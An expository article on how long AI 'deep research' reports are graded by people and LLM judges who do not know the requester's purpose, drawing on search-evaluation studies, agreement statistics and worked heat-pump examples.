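# Grading long AI research reports without knowing what the requester needed

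## What graders of research reports see and what they miss

Several AI companies sell systems, usually called "deep research", in which a large language model (LLM) searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations in response to a user's question. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) collected 100 reports from each of four such products. The reports' average length ranged from about 1,200 tokens for Perplexity to about 9,200 for Google's Gemini (a token is a little less than an English word). Such reports have no answer key, so developers have a person or another model grade them.

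The grader is rarely the person who requested the report. The requester had a reason for asking, knew some things already, worked within certain limits and had views about what counts as evidence. A grader who has only the request and the finished report must guess at this requester context.

An engineer at a housing agency and a journalist who has never written about heating might both type the request "Summarise the evidence on heat pumps in cold climates". The engineer has to set the minimum performance a heat pump must reach to qualify for a subsidy. She knows the technology well and trusts only field measurements from occupied homes. Suppose there are two reports to choose from. One consists mostly of tables of measured efficiency in monitored houses, sorted by outdoor temperature, with sample sizes and no explanation of terms. The other explains how a heat pump draws heat out of freezing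 air, why that gets harder as the temperature drops and what the public dispute is about. Its numbers come from manufacturers' laboratory ratings. The engineer would use the first report and discard the second, and the journalist would do the opposite.

### From request to grade

Fan and colleagues describe three stages in a deep research run. In the interaction stage, the system turns a vague request into a research objective, and some products ask the user clarifying questions. The system then searches and reads in the investigation stage and writes the report in the synthesis stage. Users can supply context during the interaction stage, but an evaluation may omit that stage. For the tests in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the developers gave their system only the task prompt and kept the scoring criteria and reference reports for the judge.

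Then the report goes to a grader, often a contract worker. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people with graduate degrees through the freelance platform Upwork, at about $31 an hour, to rank reports on computer science questions. Ranking three reports took them 45 to 50 minutes. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 annotators with at least a master's degree. Each annotator saw a query above two anonymous reports, placed side by side, and had to choose one report. The guidelines told annotators to begin by noting the needs expressed in the query, including the "intended audience or tone", which they would have to guess for the heat-pump request.

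The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes ADR-Bench, a benchmark from the company StepFun. StepFun had finance and law experts write the questions and scoring criteria in those two fields, while evaluators it had trained compared reports on everything else.

When there are too many reports for people to read, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that they have prompted or trained to grade. Fan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a quality prompt containing the research question, the report and five scales from 0 to 4, the last of which is headed "Overall, do you like this report?" GPT-4o isn't using the report to set a subsidy or write an article, so its score on that scale can't measure how useful the report is to a particular reader.

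Developers use the grades to compare systems and to train them. The LongCat developers, for instance, compared their system with the deep research products of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on an in-house benchmark with an automatic evaluator. In training by reinforcement learning, the model writes a report, a judge scores it, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of report more likely. StepFun trained a cheaper judge that receives the query, a list of criteria and the report, and its score becomes the reward. Lv and colleagues used their annotators' votes to train a model that writes criteria for any new query. They then had an LLM judge score reports against those criteria and trained the report-writing model on the scores. An annotator's guess about who wanted the report therefore affects the report-writing model indirectly, through the model that writes the criteria and the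 judge that applies them.

### Four things the request leaves out

In *Towards Personalized Deep Research*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) paired 50 research tasks with 25 volunteers who supplied real personal details. They argued that a person's needs, preferences, budget and prior knowledge strongly influence the decisions a report has to serve. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) adds that user context can shape the scope of the research, which kinds of evidence take priority and the criteria for synthesis. Splitting this context into purpose, prior knowledge, constraints and unstated standards helps with grading, because each can reverse a verdict in a different way.

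StepFun instructs its evaluators to set priorities according to the query's purpose. If the requester wants to learn, evaluators should put clear logic and gradual deepening ahead of varied data. If the query serves a decision, they should put hard data and comparisons ahead of polished prose. But the heat-pump request has the same wording whether it comes from the engineer, who has a decision to make, or the journalist, who wants to learn. An evaluator who follows the instructions exactly will therefore pick the tables or the explainer depending on which requester they imagine.

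How much of a report is new to a reader depends on what they already know. The engineer knows that the coefficient of performance is the heat a pump delivers divided by the electricity it uses, so she has to skip three pages explaining it. The journalist can't understand the tables without those pages. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), the research tool MyScholarQA infers a scientist's profile from their papers. It separates what they know from how they do research, how they write, whom their work affects and what they believe. Some of those entries, especially research style and beliefs, belong with unstated standards, so the four parts overlap.

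Constraints are limits an answer has to work within, such as a budget, a deadline, a legal jurisdiction or a climate. If the engineer's agency covers a region where winter nights reach −25 °C, a careful study from a mild coast is of little use to her, and a grader can't learn this from her request. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a fact about the user "load-bearing" if changing it can alter which option suits the user better. They changed one such fact at a time, kept the rest of the user's background the same, and compared the full research reports that resulted. The final recommendations averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 means that every pair of reports differs in the expected direction and 0 means no net difference. An LLM judged the pairs and could settle only 63% of them, and the experiment didn't measure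 whether users were happier. In the pairs it could settle, changing one fact was usually enough to change the recommendation. A grader who doesn't know that fact can't tell which of the two recommendations is right.

Unstated standards are the hardest thing for graders to notice, because a report can follow the request exactly and still apply the wrong ones. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents, one on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts prioritised long-term growth and some prioritised resilience, but none explained how to judge either. Neither agent asked what the priority meant in any of the 36 runs. Of the 24 reports with a priority, 21 focused on it. But among the growth reports that ranked the companies, the OpenAI agent's reports weighed growth against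 risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic agent's reports went by the pace of growth and favoured Alphabet. (The agents also differed in tools and settings, so the split may not come from the models.) A grader who checks whether the report concentrated on growth will pass both, even though one of them favours the wrong company by the standard the investor had in mind.

Scoring criteria can capture some unstated standards. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes "implicit requirements", points that a well-informed person would expect even if the request does not mention them, such as the side effects or costs of a medical treatment. This works for expectations that most informed readers share. But the engineer's refusal to accept laboratory ratings is her own standard, or her agency's, and nobody could infer it from the request.

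Some aspects of quality don't depend on the reader. A citation that doesn't support its claim is a fault for both the engineer and the journalist, so Liang and colleagues score factual reliability separately from fit to the user. They also score general quality (depth, logic, clarity) "regardless of user profiles". But clarity does seem to depend on the reader, because a table that is clear to the engineer is opaque to the journalist.

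### Missing context and missing expertise

Hiring better graders prevents some bad grades. A heat-pump specialist would notice if a report confused efficiency on a laboratory test day with efficiency over a whole winter. But the specialist doesn't know whether the request came from a housing agency or a newspaper, and may well prefer the tables because they suit specialists. The journalist knows why she asked and can tell whether the explainer helped her, but she can't tell whether its numbers are right.

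Grading procedures mostly address graders' expertise. Lv and colleagues let annotators flag a pair of reports as "outside expertise" and passed flagged pairs to someone else, but they had no flag for not knowing what the requester wanted. The meaning of "expert" also needs checking, since *ResearchRubrics* uses it for people with a strong background in science or engineering and skill in designing tasks, who work only in familiar domains but need not specialize in each prompt's topic.

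Hwang and colleagues came closest to varying both the graders' expertise and their knowledge of the context behind a question. In one arm of their study, experts graded reports on existing questions close to their own field. In another, each expert wrote five new questions, ideally from current or past research, and graded the answers. The comparison is valuable, but in the second arm the experts both knew the topics more deeply and knew why they had asked the questions. Hwang and colleagues attributed the differences they found to depth of expertise, but their design can't rule out that context explains some of them.

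### How graders give a verdict, and how to tell whether they agree

The simplest verdict is a pairwise preference, in which the grader picks the better of two reports and doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. Other evaluations use scores. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses human verdicts from an earlier benchmark, for which three experts rated each report from 0 to 100 on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability.

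A rubric is a list of criteria against which the grader checks a report item by item. Items usually carry weights. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. To get a score on their benchmark, *Dr.Credit* (2026) adds up the weights of all the items that apply to the report and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

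where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $v_k$ is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it doesn't. Say a heat-pump rubric gives 5 for field measurements, 3 for running costs, 2 for a plain explanation of the technology and −4 for passing off laboratory ratings as field results. A report with field measurements and running costs that also commits the fault scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 0.4. The weights already contain a view about the reader, since the engineer would give the plain explanation nothing.

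Developers train a reward model on many graders' verdicts to predict the score of a new report. If the verdicts are pairwise preferences, it learns to give the preferred report the higher score. Developers then use it in place of the graders when they train the model that writes reports, and it can score far more reports than people could read.

Researchers most often check graders against each other using percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. This figure is simple but easy to misread. Two graders who chose between two reports by flipping coins would agree half the time, and where ties are allowed, the rule for counting them can change the figure considerably.

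Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take two graders who each choose the longer report in 90 of 100 pairs. By chance alone they would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, and an observed agreement of 91%, which sounds excellent, gives a kappa of only 0.5. When Sharma and Suchdev independently labelled 90 of their agents' search queries, kappa was 1.00 on whether a query concerned growth and 0.84 on whether it concerned resilience. Those are high values, and the two coders had written rules for what counted. No comparable rule settles which of two heat-pump reports is better.

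Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the engineer ranks four reports A, B, C, D and the journalist ranks them C, A, B, D, they agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Hwang and colleagues use a variant, tau-b, that allows for ties.

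They also distinguish two levels at which graders can agree. System-level agreement is about which product is better on average over many requests. Instance-level agreement is about particular reports, and it matters more to a requester, who receives only one. System-level agreement can be high while instance-level agreement is low, because the peculiarities of individual requesters tend to cancel out in an average.

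### Where the requests come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of requests with a method for scoring the answers. Hwang and colleagues tabulated 12 report benchmarks that check their automatic scores against human verdicts. Two take their requests from real users, four use requests curated by experts, two use requests people wrote for the benchmark, three use synthetic requests, and one derives its tasks from paper abstracts. All 12 assigned questions to graders at random. Only Hwang and colleagues' study also had graders choose questions near their field or write their own.

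Carefully curated tasks can still leave out the requester. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) worked out the mix of topics in 44,019 real requests, then invited people with doctorates or long professional experience to propose 100 tasks in the same proportions. The topics therefore reflect real demand, but the tasks don't come from the people who made those requests. *MiroEval* (2026) modelled 65 requests on patterns from a closed internal test, rewrote them to protect privacy, and generated another 35 automatically from web trends. This rewriting is proper, but it may well remove details that would have told a grader who was asking. Sharma and colleagues drew task ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. For *LifeSearch* (2026), hired crowd workers drafted the 203 tasks and experts refined them.

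Synthetic requests have no real requester. Lv and colleagues built a graph of linked entities from web pages, had a language model turn paths through the graph into questions, and had GPT-5 rephrase the questions to sound like a user's. Their annotators then judged which report was more useful to a reader with the need expressed in the query. For StepFun's training data, a model first wrote a hidden summary of a task and the scoring criteria, and the request was written afterwards to match them. The summary describes the task more fully than the request does, but a model made it up. *DRBench Pro* (2026) was built starting from entities on Wikipedia pages. Ten PhD-level annotators rated its reports from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality, with three annotators per case.

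The requests in ADR-Bench are an exception, since StepFun took its 70 general-domain queries from real business use, where somebody needed the answers. StepFun also asks evaluators whether a report reflects the "background and deep intent" of the query. That is the right thing to ask, but the evaluators have to work out the background from the query itself.

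## How the requester's judgement differs from a stranger's

Like StepFun, search engine companies have long relied on strangers, paying assessors to judge the results of other people's queries. Some researchers have tested this practice by having the person who made a query and several strangers judge the same results. These studies all cover lists of links or single documents, which are much shorter and simpler than a research report, but they isolate the requester's advantage better than any work on reports described so far.

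### Searchers judging results for their own queries

The most direct comparison is *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013), which used Google's search results. Over 19 weeks, Chouldechova and Mease repeatedly asked a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to look through their own Google search history and submit one query they had typed for personal reasons. They collected 23,530 queries this way, and they call the person who supplied a query its owner.

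They then ran six experiments. An assessor saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side and picked the side they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query", or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors drawn at random from the same pool. The screen didn't show whose query it was, so owners could recognise their own only from memory.

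In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease knew which set of results was better on average because they had deliberately made the other worse. They relied on the principle that Google's own ranking beats any reshuffling of it. In one experiment, both sets began with Google's top result, but one continued with results 12 to 20 and the other with results 42 to 50. In another, they used only queries of five or more words and took the weaker set from a search without the third word, such as "Chase Freedom double warranty" instead of "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty".

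Choosing the better set scored +1, having no preference scored 0, and choosing the worse set scored −1. Owners averaged higher than strangers in all five experiments, by 0.003 to 0.049, and the gap was statistically significant in three. Even the largest gap is small, equivalent to about five in every hundred owners picking the better set where a stranger would have had no preference.

A small gap can still save a lot of work. To show that one set is better, an evaluation needs roughly

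$$n > \frac{C^2}{m^2}$$

assessors, where $m$ is the mean score and $C$ depends on the spread of the scores and the confidence required. Since $m$ is squared, a fixed gap matters most when the two sets are close in quality. If strangers average 0.05 and owners 0.09, and the spread is the same, owners cut the number of assessors by 69%. If strangers average 0.35 and owners 0.39, the saving is only 19%. The table gives the smallest number of assessors that would have established the difference at 95% confidence in each experiment.

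| How the weaker set differed | Owners needed | Strangers needed | Saving | Was the owner–stranger gap significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 replaced results 12–20 | 19 | 24 | 21% | Yes |
| Two results from places 2–5 traded places with two from 6–10 | 191 | 322 | 41% | Yes |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% | No |
| Result 21 moved up to fifth place in a list of results 1 and 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% | No |
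| Results for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% | Yes |

Owners may have recognised the page Google showed them when they first searched, which could have helped them in the experiments where the better set was Google's actual top ten. The comparison of results 12 to 20 with results 42 to 50 avoids this problem because both sets differed from the original page in every place but the first. Owners still did significantly better in that comparison.

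The design probably also hides some of the owners' advantage, because it defines "better" as better for searchers on average. An owner with an unusual purpose who sensibly prefers the set that Google ranks lower is counted as mistaken.

The sixth experiment had no known right answer. It tested a real change to Google's search algorithm, which affected 4,420 of the queries. Assessors had earlier judged the change fairly negatively, while data from real people's searches (live traffic) looked much more neutral. The experiment reproduced this split, with strangers again leaning against the change and owners roughly neutral. For anyone who grades on behalf of others, this is the paper's most interesting result, since it suggests that strangers can collectively misjudge a whole system. It also has the weakest evidence, because Chouldechova and Mease couldn't describe the change or publish the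 traffic data. They admit that readers have little reason to find the argument convincing.

They also acknowledge that it is hard to get grades from query owners. A company can't trace the people behind the queries in its logs and ask them to grade. Assessors who volunteer queries drop out over time, and their queries are not typical, with about half as many spelling errors as a random sample from Google's logs. In each experiment, only 39% to 55% of the queries had a verdict from both the owner and at least one stranger.

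### Topic authors, experts and outsiders

Owners know why they searched, but they usually also know more about the subject than a random assessor does, and the Google experiments can't separate these advantages. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, used a design that could separate them. They worked with a test collection, which is a fixed set of documents and search topics with judgements of which documents are relevant to which topic. "Gold" judges had created the topics and were experts in the search task. "Silver" judges were experts in the task but hadn't created the topics, and "bronze" judges were not experts and hadn't created the topics. Gold and silver judges therefore differ mainly in whether they created the topics, since their expertise is roughly the same.

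Agreement was low across all three groups. According to Chouldechova and Mease, who reviewed the study, gold judges (experts who wrote the topics) agreed more with silver judges (experts who didn't) than with bronze judges (who were neither experts nor topic writers). So expertise explains some of the difference between a requester's judgement and a stranger's, but another expert still isn't a substitute for the person who wrote the topic.

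It is less clear how much this matters for comparing systems, and the two versions of the paper's abstract draw different conclusions. Both report "consistent but small differences" in the scores and rankings of search systems, depending on who judged. The version on Microsoft's site concludes that bronze judges may not be able to stand in for the others. The version that the US standards institute NIST lists under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008) concludes that they may, "with some caution". Since the findings are the same, the versions differ over how much change in a ranking is acceptable.

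In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) acted as the gold judges themselves. The seven researchers wrote 50 topics about things they wanted to know, and judged about 207 web pages for each. Five computer science students and five professional labellers then judged the same pages. These outsiders did see a sentence describing what the topic's writer wanted, such as "I want to know the details regarding Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru."

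Both groups of outsiders were more generous than the authors, who marked 3,179 pages as relevant or highly relevant. The labellers marked 3,762 and the students 4,749. Sakai and colleagues also ranked 18 search runs by each set of judgements on the same 25 topics. The labellers' ranking resembled the authors' fairly well, with a Kendall's tau between 0.52 and 0.80 depending on the measure of quality. The students' ranking resembled it much less (0.25 to 0.49). A tau of 0.25 means that the two rankings put only about 62% of pairs in the same order. The estimates are rough with so few topics, but the labellers were clearly better substitutes for the authors than the students were. They also spent about twice as long on each page, so some of what looks like missing context in a stranger's judgement may just be a lack of care.

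The topic authors made mistakes too. Sakai and colleagues found 218 pages that an author had marked as not relevant but both outsiders had marked as relevant, with at least one outsider rating the page highly relevant. When the authors looked at these pages again, they reversed their verdicts on 102 (47%), leaving notes such as "I don't know why I missed this." For the topic "PS5 price", the author reversed 14 of 15 verdicts.

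That number needs careful handling because the 218 pages were the most suspicious cases among 5,129 judgements, and the requesters knew that outsiders had found these pages relevant, which may have swayed them. Nobody rechecked the pages that requesters had accepted and outsiders had rejected. Still, the result shows that a requester's first verdict can't be treated as the truth, because someone who knows exactly what she wants can still overlook it on page 150.

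Telling everyone the purpose doesn't make them agree either. Scholer, Turpin and Wu (2008), in *Measuring User Relevance Criteria*, asked 40 students to imagine they were writing a report on a topic, such as the evidence that aspirin may help prevent cancer. The students read a full description of the information need and marked each document as relevant if they would use anything in it. Twenty-four rejected at least half of the documents that the official judges had graded as relevant (the middle of three grades), and six accepted at least half of those the judges had rejected. Only about 12 students applied roughly the same standard as the judges. The students shared a purpose but had different unstated standards for how useful a document has to be before it's worth using.

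### Assessors disagree, but systems keep their order

Information retrieval researchers have known about this disagreement since the 1960s, and most of them kept using strangers as judges. Their main justification comes from *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000). Voorhees worked at NIST, which has run the TREC search evaluations for many years. For one year's topics, NIST had the person who wrote each topic judge the documents, then had two other assessors rejudge a sample of them.

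The assessors disagreed a great deal. The author and a second assessor agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that either of them marked as relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) notes that the sample contained a far larger share of the relevant documents than of the irrelevant ones, which inflates these figures, and estimates 30% and 35% for the full set. Yet when Voorhees ranked search systems by different assessors' judgements, the rankings were nearly identical. NIST gives an average tau of 0.938, which means that about 97% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

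The finding is solid but narrower than people often assume. Voorhees stresses in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that it applies only to comparisons between systems, because a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes. The more important limit here is that the second assessors had a good deal of context. Each TREC topic came with a description of about 20 words and a narrative of about 65 words, which set out the criteria for relevance. Voorhees showed that system rankings hold when the assessor changes but both assessors have read the same brief, and this doesn't cover a grader who has only a one-line request.

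Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise without the brief, using the 43 queries of a popular 2019 TREC collection. The queries came from Bing's search logs, averaged about eight words and had no description or narrative. Eight retrieval researchers, two per query, judged the passages again on a four-point scale. Their exact agreement with the original grades was close to chance. The finer scale explains part of this, because agreement rose to about Voorhees's level when Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant.

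They also asked the annotators to write down what they thought each searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined someone whose brother or sister has cerebral palsy and who wants to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who already knows both conditions and needs only the link between them. The second annotator rejected nearly every passage. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both annotators imagined a searcher who wanted the distance or travel time, but they disagreed over whether a passage that says only that the airport is near Paris is worth anything.

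Again the systems mostly kept their order: rankings based only on the new annotators' judgements had an average tau of 0.88 with the official ranking. The exceptions were some of the systems that used LLMs to rank passages, or had learned from such systems, which shifted a lot. Traditional keyword systems barely moved. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning on one set of judgements may have fitted newer systems to one reading of each query, but they attribute GPT-4o's drop, the largest, to its sensitivity to the order in which it received the passages.

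The original TREC assessors hadn't typed the Bing queries either, so all the judges in the study were strangers. The study shows that different strangers rank systems in much the same way, but it didn't test whether the searchers would have agreed with any of them.

### When missing context averages out

These stable rankings support a serious objection to worrying about requester context at all. A grader who doesn't know who asked will sometimes prefer a report that the requester would have thrown away. On this view, though, her mistakes should favour each system about equally often, so they cancel out over many requests and the better system still ranks higher.

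Whether strangers' verdicts can still rank systems correctly depends on how their mistakes are distributed. Suppose systems A and B both answer 100 requests, and A's report would serve the requester better in 60 cases and B's in the other 40. Strangers pick the wrong report 30% of the time, whichever system's report is better. A then loses 18 of its 60 wins and gains 12 of B's 40, finishing with 60 − 18 + 12 = 54. A still leads, but by 8 wins instead of 20.

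In general, if A deserves to win a share $p$ of the requests, and strangers err at rate $a$ when A deserved to win and at rate $b$ when B did, the share of wins they award to A is

$$\hat{p} = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

When both error rates equal $e$, this comes to $\tfrac{1}{2} + (p - \tfrac{1}{2})(1 - 2e)$. A's lead shrinks as $e$ grows, but A doesn't fall behind unless strangers are wrong more than half the time. So the objection is right about errors that don't depend on the system.

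Now suppose A writes reports like the engineer's tables of field measurements and B writes reports like the journalist's explainer. Strangers reading outside their own field find the explainer more pleasant, so they wrongly choose B in 40% of the cases where A deserved to win, and wrongly choose A in only 10% of the cases where B did. A loses 24 wins and gains 4, so B now wins by 60 to 40, although the strangers made fewer mistakes than before (28 instead of 30). Grading ten thousand requests would only make the evaluators more certain of the wrong answer. Adding more strangers for each request wouldn't help either if they all lean the same way, and their agreement would look reassuring.

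Real strangers' errors do seem to be partly of this second kind. In the data Voorhees used, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that the chance of a second assessor reversing the first assessor's judgement depends strongly on how highly the search systems had ranked the document, so the errors aren't independent of what the systems do. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, found that large, systematic errors by some assessors can have a large effect on system rankings. In their simulations, overly strict assessors left the rankings stable and overly generous ones disrupted them. This is a concern because the outsiders in Sakai and colleagues' study erred on the generous side.

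Consistency checks won't catch this, because labellers can do well on them by applying any standard steadily, even one the requester doesn't hold. Sakai and colleagues repeatedly split their topics in half at random and measured how well the system rankings from the two halves matched. On the two steadiest measures of quality, the professional labellers' judgements gave more consistent rankings than the authors' own.

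Google's sixth experiment comes closest to a real case of B beating A. If the live traffic was a fair guide, strangers marked down a change over thousands of queries even though searchers didn't mind it. This is only one case, and Google noticed it because the evidence already conflicted. The search studies suggest that averaging usually protects comparisons between clearly different systems, provided graders are careful and have a description of what the requester wants. It protects them much less when the systems are close or when one has a style that strangers like.

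### From search results to long reports

Report benchmarks are usually too small for even random grading errors to cancel out. In the example with 30% random errors, showing at 95% confidence that A is ahead takes about 90 requests if the requesters grade and about 600 if strangers do. DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks and LifeSearch has 203. Search companies can use thousands of queries because judging ten links is much quicker and cheaper than grading a report.

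The gap between requesters and strangers is probably also wider for reports than for search results, although none of these studies measured it. A searcher with ten links can pick the one that suits her purpose. In a report, the AI has already chosen which evidence to include, how much to explain and often what to recommend, and each of those choices can suit one requester but not another. Chouldechova and Mease showed everyone the same results for a given query. They expected the gap to grow once search engines tailored results to each user, perhaps until strangers' verdicts became "completely useless for many experiments". Deep research products that ask clarifying questions before they start are already tailoring their reports to the requester.

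A detailed request can narrow the gap between a stranger's judgement and the requester's, and people can put far more into a request for a report than into a search box. A grader who reads a detailed request is closer to Voorhees's assessors, with their 65-word narratives, than to Parry and colleagues' annotators. The heat-pump request, at nine words, is not that detailed. Length also makes judging harder for requesters as well as strangers. In the study by Scholer and colleagues, students sped up so much over two hours of judging that the researchers dropped everyone's last topic from the analysis. A requester who skims the last third of a 9,000-word report may miss the thing she asked for, as Sakai and colleagues did with much shorter pages.

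Researchers could copy part of Google's design by damaging a finished report in a known way and testing whether the requester identifies the better version more reliably than strangers do. This would work for damage that nobody wants, such as citations attached to the wrong claims. It would fail where the requester's context matters most, because which version is better would depend on who asked for the report. Cutting the three pages that explain how a heat pump works, for example, would make the report worse for the journalist but better for the engineer.

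## Why graders of the same report disagree

The engineer and the journalist would choose different heat-pump reports, and both would be right because they need different things. But graders also disagree when one of them misreads a table or dislikes bullet points, and telling them who requested the report wouldn't resolve those disagreements. Anyone who attributes a disagreement to missing context first has to rule out these other causes.

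### Four parts of a grade

A simple model treats the grade that grader $i$ gives report $r$ as a sum:

$$g_{ir} = Q_r + F(r, c_i) + T_{ir} + E_{ir}$$

$Q_r$ is quality that any reader would value, such as citations that support their claims. $F(r, c_i)$ is how well the report fits $c_i$, the grader's idea of the requester's context, which may be a guess. $T_{ir}$ is the grader's own taste, which she would apply no matter who requested the report. $E_{ir}$ is error, such as a misread sentence or a lapse of attention. In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the report with the higher total.

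Suppose the heat-pump tables are worth 6 points to anyone and the explainer 5, and a report gets 3 more points if it suits the requester. A grader who imagines that the requester is an engineer scores them 9 and 5, while a grader who imagines a journalist scores them 6 and 8. If both learn that the requester is a housing agency, which the tables suit, both score them 9 and 5 and choose the tables, unless one of them likes readable prose enough to give the explainer more than 4 extra points.

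Giving graders the requester's true context removes the disagreement that comes from imagining different requesters, but it doesn't change the graders' tastes. It may also prevent a few errors, because a grader who knows which parts matter is less likely to skim them.

To see how much agreement might rise, suppose that the four parts vary independently from one pair of reports to the next, contribute equally to the gap between the two reports, and follow bell curves. Two graders then choose the same report with probability

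$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the gaps that the two graders see. If each grader imagines a different requester, they have only quality in common, so $\rho$ is 1/4 and they agree on 58% of pairs. If they all have the same requester in mind, $\rho$ is 1/2 and they agree on 67%. The table adds how often a grader picks the report that the requester herself would pick, assuming that her choice depends only on quality and fit to her real context, and that a wrong guess about her is unrelated to the truth.

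| What the graders assume | Agreement with each other | Agreement with the requester |
|---|---|---|
| Each imagines a different requester | 58% | 62% |
| All imagine the same wrong requester | 67% | 62% |
| All know the true requester | 67% | 75% |

Agreement between graders rises by the same amount whether they all learn the truth or all make the same mistake. The equal split is only an illustration. With any split, graders may agree because they share a wrong idea of who requested the report.

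### Five experts and 600 comparisons

Hwang and colleagues measured disagreement over long reports in more detail than most studies do. Their five experts (four computer scientists and a mathematician) read a question and three reports, then awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The instructions told them to follow their own preferences, which left room for differences of taste. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions. Each set of three reports contains three pairs, so there were 600 pairwise comparisons.

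The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. If one called a tie and the other named a winner, that counted as a disagreement. If the experts had used all three verdicts equally often, they would have agreed on a third of pairs by chance, and 55.0% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.3.

Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if a tie against a winner earns half credit. But the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs, so half credit could raise agreement from 55% to at most 77.5%. Full credit would fit the 82.9% figure, and would mean that the experts named opposite winners in about 17% of pairs. Most of their disagreements would then be about whether two reports differed enough to matter.

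The experts' verdicts were used to check the LLM judge in the ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge scores a report by averaging four measures: how many of the expected points it covers, how much of it is relevant, how many of its claims are supported by their sources, and how many of its citations support the claims they accompany. The judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. When both experts gave the same verdict, the judge matched it 62.4% of the time.

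The judge agreed with the experts more when ranking systems (tau-b 0.40) than when judging particular reports (0.25). The system-level figure compares only six systems, so one unusual system can change it a lot. The judge ranked Elicit, a research assistant, second, while the experts ranked it fifth. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format to hide which system wrote each one, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports worse to read. If so, the experts' shared dislike of those reports came from the experiment's formatting.

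Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge with other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI changed little. Agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%, while the judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.92. The judges therefore had a lot in common that the experts didn't share. They may all have judged quality better than the experts did, or they may all have made the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

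Hwang and colleagues also compared each expert's rankings with that expert's scores for the separate measures. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, and another's followed relevance and support for claims. Hwang and colleagues conclude that each expert has a personal notion of a good answer. The results are consistent with differences in taste, but equally consistent with the experts having imagined different requesters. An expert who pictures a student writing a literature review, for example, will care more about citations. Parry and colleagues asked their annotators what they thought each searcher wanted, but Hwang and colleagues did not ask their experts this.

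Asking more specific questions removed some of the disagreement, even without any information about the requester. In two smaller experiments, the judge's coverage score matched the experts' overall preferences on about 25% of pairs. When the experts rated coverage directly, the score matched their ratings on 58% to 60%. Disagreement was still common on a narrow factual question, where knowing more about the requester would not settle it. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims against the cited sources, and the judge agreed with them 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. When they disagreed, the researchers were stricter than the judge 85% of the time.

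### Questions that experts chose or wrote themselves

The same two smaller experiments come closest to testing what happens when graders know why a question was asked. In one, the experts picked existing questions near their own field, and in the other, they wrote their own. The judge agreed with the experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs when they picked the questions and 57.3% when they wrote them.

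Hwang and colleagues infer that an LLM judge can stand in for a researcher from a neighbouring field but not for a specialist. Missing context would also lower the judge's agreement with specialists.

However, the drop may not be real. The match rate fell from 39 out of 60 to 43 out of 75, a difference of 7.7 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +24. That interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the three pairs from each question were independent.

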